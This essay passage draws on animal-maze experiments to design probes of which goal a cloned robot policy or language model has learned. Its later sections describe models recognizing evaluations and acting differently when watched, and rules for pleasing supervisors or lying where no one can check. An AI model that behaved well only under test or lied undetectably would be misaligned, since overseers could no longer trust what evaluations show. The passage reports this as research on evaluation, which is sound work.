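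*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how much compounding error matters in practice. A simulated robot had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a tabletop. The policies predicted 15 actions at a time and carried out some of them before taking a new observation. If compounding error were the main problem, policies should do better with less frequent observations, because each new decision is another chance to go wrong. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted demonstrator, the best policy did carry out four actions between observations. With 200 or more, policies did best with a new observation after every action or nearly every action, so compounding error had become a secondary problem.

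Human demonstrators caused a bigger problem because they pause and adjust for reasons that don't show in the latest images. A policy that received only two frames couldn't tell how long it had been pausing. It sometimes hovered over the table leg and repeated its approach without ever grasping the leg. An experimenter could mistake this hovering for confusion about the target, but it would also appear in the unchanged control.

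Zeng and colleagues tested the policies on the task they had practiced. A probe puts a policy in a situation that nobody recorded, where more demonstrations of the usual kind may not help. Accumulated errors should do the most damage when the experimenter starts the arm from a new position or blocks its path, because much of the movement is then unfamiliar. A swap test is less vulnerable, since the arm starts from its usual position and the first part of its reach may already show where it is heading. Switching between practiced instructions in an unchanged scene is even less vulnerable. In any of these tests, accumulated errors would be unlikely to bring the arm to the bottle's old spot repeatedly.

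A recovery system that corrects the policy when it drifts is useful in a working robot but unhelpful in a probe, because it has its own information about the task. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), replacing familiar objects with others cut a robot policy's average success to 10 percent, and a recovery method guided by a vision-language model raised it to 53 percent. But if the arm reaches the bottle in a probe, the experimenter can't tell whether the policy or the recovery system was responsible.

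A better fix is to teach the basic skills first. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated arena for animal experiments, with walls, ramps, tunnels, movable boxes and food. They noted that researchers who test animals take some abilities for granted, such as moving around, recognizing shapes and wanting a reward. Artificial agents may lack all of these, so they supplied a playground where agents could learn to avoid obstacles and push things. They kept the test tasks secret until the end of a competition, because practice on similar mazes would have spoiled a test of navigation.

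*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 900 tasks, up from 300 in the first version, and separate libraries that include over 12,000 tests of whether an agent can track hidden objects. These collections mainly test whether an agent has an ability, and the agents usually learn from reward. The tests were not designed to find out which of several equally successful rules a cloned policy has learned.

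For a gripper, the equivalent of the playground would be demonstrations of reaching for other objects all over the table, while the bottle stays in one spot. The arm would then have the skill to reach for the bottle in a new position. But the extra practice could change the result, because a policy that has learned to reach for other objects wherever they are may learn to do the same with the bottle.

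Experimenters can also keep the probe as difficult as the original task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, so a harder probe could have made it seem less goal-directed. The researchers therefore rotated and reflected the grids or swapped the start and the goal, which kept the shortest route the same length. Performance did not change significantly. Matching difficulty is harder with a real arm, because two reaches of equal length may require very different joint movements.

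### Hunger and what counts as a goal

A rat that enters the wrong arm of a maze goes without food, but a policy trained by cloning faces no such consequence for its actions during training. The demonstrator wanted the bottle, so the word "goal" may apply better to that person than to the network that copied the movements.

A trained policy doesn't get hungry, so outcome devaluation can't be used in its original form, only through substitutes such as changing the instruction. Speed is also a poor measure of motivation, because a policy's speed mostly reflects how fast its demonstrators moved. Swap tests still work, because they show which object or location guides the arm even if the arm has no motivation.

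Whether a policy that passes such tests has a goal depends on how "goal" is defined. John McCarthy and Daniel Dennett hold that it makes sense to attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps explain and predict its behavior. *Agents and Devices* (2018) illustrates this with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room at this temperature" is about as simple a description as "if it's too cold, start heating". A network that plays Go without searching ahead may only react to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights.

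*Goal Misgeneralization* also takes this view, since its definition requires no internal representation or desire. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns the idea into a measure of how well an agent's behavior fits the pursuit of a given outcome. The measure allows for different levels of skill, so an unskilled agent can still count as pursuing an outcome.

Jerry Fodor and Ned Block argued that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a related definition, under which a policy must consistently choose its behavior by predicting whether it will lead to certain favored outcomes. Suppose a gripper steers toward whatever looks like a bottle. It doesn't have the goal of reaching the bottle in this sense, because it never considers what its movements will bring about, though it does have that goal if all we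 require is that attributing the goal helps us predict its behavior. If someone put the bottle in a closed drawer, a policy that predicts outcomes might open the drawer, while the gripper would have nothing to steer toward.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for internal goals in a language model that writes code. They counted something as a goal only if it formed before the action, lasted while the model carried the action out, and could be achieved by different means. Each prompt listed two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list contained any palindromes. The researchers found 122 attention heads (parts that carry information from one position in the text to another) whose activity reflected the next task. They copied this activity into a separate run of the model and asked the model what operation was under way. When the activity was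 recorded three tokens before the relevant code began, the model described at least part of the right operation more than 90 percent of the time.

When the researchers copied the activity into a program in another language, the model wrote at least part of the same operation in that language up to 96 percent of the time. So the activity specified the operation but not the exact words. The model did not rely on the 122 heads alone. When the researchers cut them off from the prompt, the model kept most of its performance, which dropped sharply only when they cut off a broader set of 250.

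Language models learn largely by imitating human text, so the experiment is some evidence that imitators can have goals in a fairly demanding sense. But the tasks came from the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading them instead of carrying a lasting intention. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had any goal beyond those tasks. An imitator might also represent the demonstrator's goal only to predict the demonstrator's next action. If it always acts on that prediction, it may behave just as it would if the goal were its own.

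Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can measure goals objectively. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. Even if the mouse runs to the cheese, we can't tell whether it wants that piece or any piece, or whether it wants to eat now or later. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Their objection doesn't affect a narrower result, such as that a gripper went to the bottle in 18 of 20 swaps, but it does count against concluding that "the gripper wants the bottle" without saying what further predictions follow.

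### Evolution and pretraining

Rats evolved to find their way around, so a rat brings some innate sense of space to its first maze. A vision-language-action model starts with knowledge from images and text, which may help it recognize a bottle but doesn't necessarily help it move an arm. We therefore can't infer much about which rule a robot policy will learn first from how easily rats learn places, turns or directions.

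Pretraining also makes it harder to know what is new to a policy. An experimenter can raise a rat that has never encountered a bottle, and can search a robot's demonstrations for bottles, but searching all the pretraining data may be impossible. Swap tests can still work if the experimenter counterbalances the targets as usual, and using unfamiliar objects with invented names can reduce the effect of earlier associations.

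Unlike a rat's ability to walk, this prior knowledge can also fade while the policy learns its task. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that training a vision-language model on robot data often weakens its reasoning and understanding of images. The paper's remedy is to describe the robot's movements in ordinary language, so that the new data is more like the model's earlier training data. An experimenter should therefore test whether the finished policy, and not just the original model, can tell a bottle from a soup can.

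The module that produces a policy's movements may start with no useful prior knowledge. *APT* (2026) points out that a demonstration usually has many camera images but only one instruction, so the policy might get 300 pairs of images and actions but a single sentence. If the movement module starts from random weights, it can learn to predict actions from the images alone and ignore the instruction. *APT* proposes pretraining this module too. Without such a fix, a policy may fail a changed-instruction test even though the part that reads the instruction interpreted it correctly.

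### More training and habit

Rats often become less sensitive to a reward's value after long training. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an explanation by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, in which the brain has two systems for choosing actions. One uses a model of the world to predict what an action will lead to. The other uses stored values of actions, learned from past rewards. These stored values take longer to become reliable, so the model-based system should have more influence after moderate training.

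If habits in rats come from values learned through reward, that gives no reason to expect a cloned policy to drift toward habit, because cloning supplies no rewards. Two weeks of maze training also can't be converted into a number of gradient steps, since each of a rat's runs differs slightly from the last, while a network may process the same recording hundreds of times.

Longer training can change a network in other ways. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a general robot policy that learned to put mugs on plates in a simulator. The researchers tested it every 100 gradient steps on that task, altered versions of the task, and its older skills. With a smaller step size, it did well on the practiced task but gradually lost older skills and did worse on the altered versions. With a larger step size, performance on all three fell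 to near zero. These success rates show that further training can narrow what a policy can do, but they don't show whether it has switched from following objects to repeating a movement.

Studies have found that language models and similar networks can change strategy during training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained networks that first learned to use information in their current input, and later came to rely on a mixture of that information and what they had stored in their weights. The two strategies shared some mechanisms, so the later one had also helped the earlier one to develop.

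*Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that a model first relied on a word's position to determine its part of speech, and later on which word it was. This change could be described as a move from a place rule toward an object rule, if position in a sentence is like a place on a table, or as becoming more habitual, if stored facts are like habits. The rat results can't settle which comparison is better. Probing a gripper's network at several stages of training would show directly whether its rule had changed.

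### What copying makes possible

A network is in some respects a much better subject than a rat. Whyte had to compare different groups of rats, but an experimenter can give each probe to a fresh copy of the same network. Arghal and colleagues ran their language-model agent 3,000 times on 300 grids before altering the grids.

A simulator can also return to an exact moment. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues found the point where each failed attempt had gone wrong, reset the simulator to it and recorded a correction from there. An experimenter could use the same method to move the bottle partway through a reach, keeping everything else identical. If the hand changes course only when the bottle moves early in the reach, the policy probably stops using the bottle's position later. Exact repetition is mostly an advantage of simulation because, as Gao and colleagues point out, each attempt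 with a physical arm takes time and often requires a person to reset the scene.

Access to a network's internal activity can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activity, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If an agent moves away from the real goal but toward the goal's position on its internal map, it may have the right goal but a wrong belief about its location. From behavior alone, the agent would seem to have a different goal. Because the network may not use this map, the experimenter should also edit it and see whether the agent's route changes.

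### When the agent recognizes a test

A capable language model might work out what the experimenter hopes to see, which a rat is unlikely to do even if it notices that something about a probe is unusual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of ordinary use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

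The models may partly have been reacting to differences in writing style. Li and colleagues found that differences in which model had generated a transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings of ordinary use, and they partly corrected for this. Because they asked the models directly about finished transcripts, the results show that models can recognize tests, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then act differently.

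Acting differently in a test doesn't require sophisticated reasoning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions simulated organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behavior during evaluation and resume it afterward.

When a model can recognize a test, good results are weakened more than bad ones. A model that pursues the intended goal in a test it can recognize may do something else in ordinary use. Bad results also call for some caution, because a model might misbehave when it recognizes a simulation where its actions have no real consequences. The usual control for unfamiliarity doesn't solve the problem, since a model could recognize both the probe and the control as tests and behave well in both.

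A better approach is to start with records of ordinary use, change only the detail that separates the rival rules, and then check whether models can tell the altered records from unaltered ones. The problem of agents recognizing a test matters most for those built on capable language models. A small gripper policy trained only on images and movements could still behave differently in a laboratory than in a kitchen, but more likely because the two rooms look different.

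### Goals without a location

Mazes and tabletops are suited to testing rules about where to go, but many goals that matter in AI alignment, such as honesty, have no location. Probes can still apply to these goals, because a probe requires only a situation where rival rules predict different behavior.

In an arithmetic example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, researchers showed a language model ten dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as "j + o − 6" after asking for the values of the letters. Every dialogue had two unknown values, so the model might have learned either to ask for whatever was missing or to ask at least one question before answering. With one or three unknowns, it asked for the right values, which fits both rules, so even the seemingly harder test with three couldn't reveal the mistake. With no unknowns, it asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?", which fits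 only the second rule.

Honest behavior could have similar rival explanations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a model trained on human ratings may learn to be convincing if its supervisors sometimes reward answers that match their false beliefs. It might also learn which lies its supervisors could detect. The table shows how three simple rules would differ if supervisors prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

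| Rule | Supervisor's belief is true | Belief is false, supervisor will check | Belief is false, supervisor can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | true answer | true answer | true answer |
| Agree with the supervisor | true answer | false answer | false answer |
| Please the supervisor without getting caught | true answer | true answer | false answer |

Training only on questions from the first column would be a dual-solution task, since all three rules give the same answers. The last column separates honesty from the other two rules, but it is the hardest to test because the experimenter has to know the truth while giving the model the impression that nobody can check. If the model recognizes the test, it may expect someone to check, and the third rule would then produce a true answer.

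As with rats, a test can rule out only the explanations that someone has thought of. Arghal and colleagues did not train any new preference into their language model, and it reached the goal in 99 percent of runs on grids that also contained a useless key. The success rate alone would have suggested that the model pursued only the goal. But the researchers also checked whether the key attracted it, and found that it picked up the key in 17 percent of those runs and that three quarters of its inefficient moves were toward the key.

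A model's apparent honesty has many more possible explanations than a rat's choice between two arms of a maze, and some are hard to describe in advance. A model could give the true answer in every column of the table and still mislead people by leaving out a fact that would have changed their minds.
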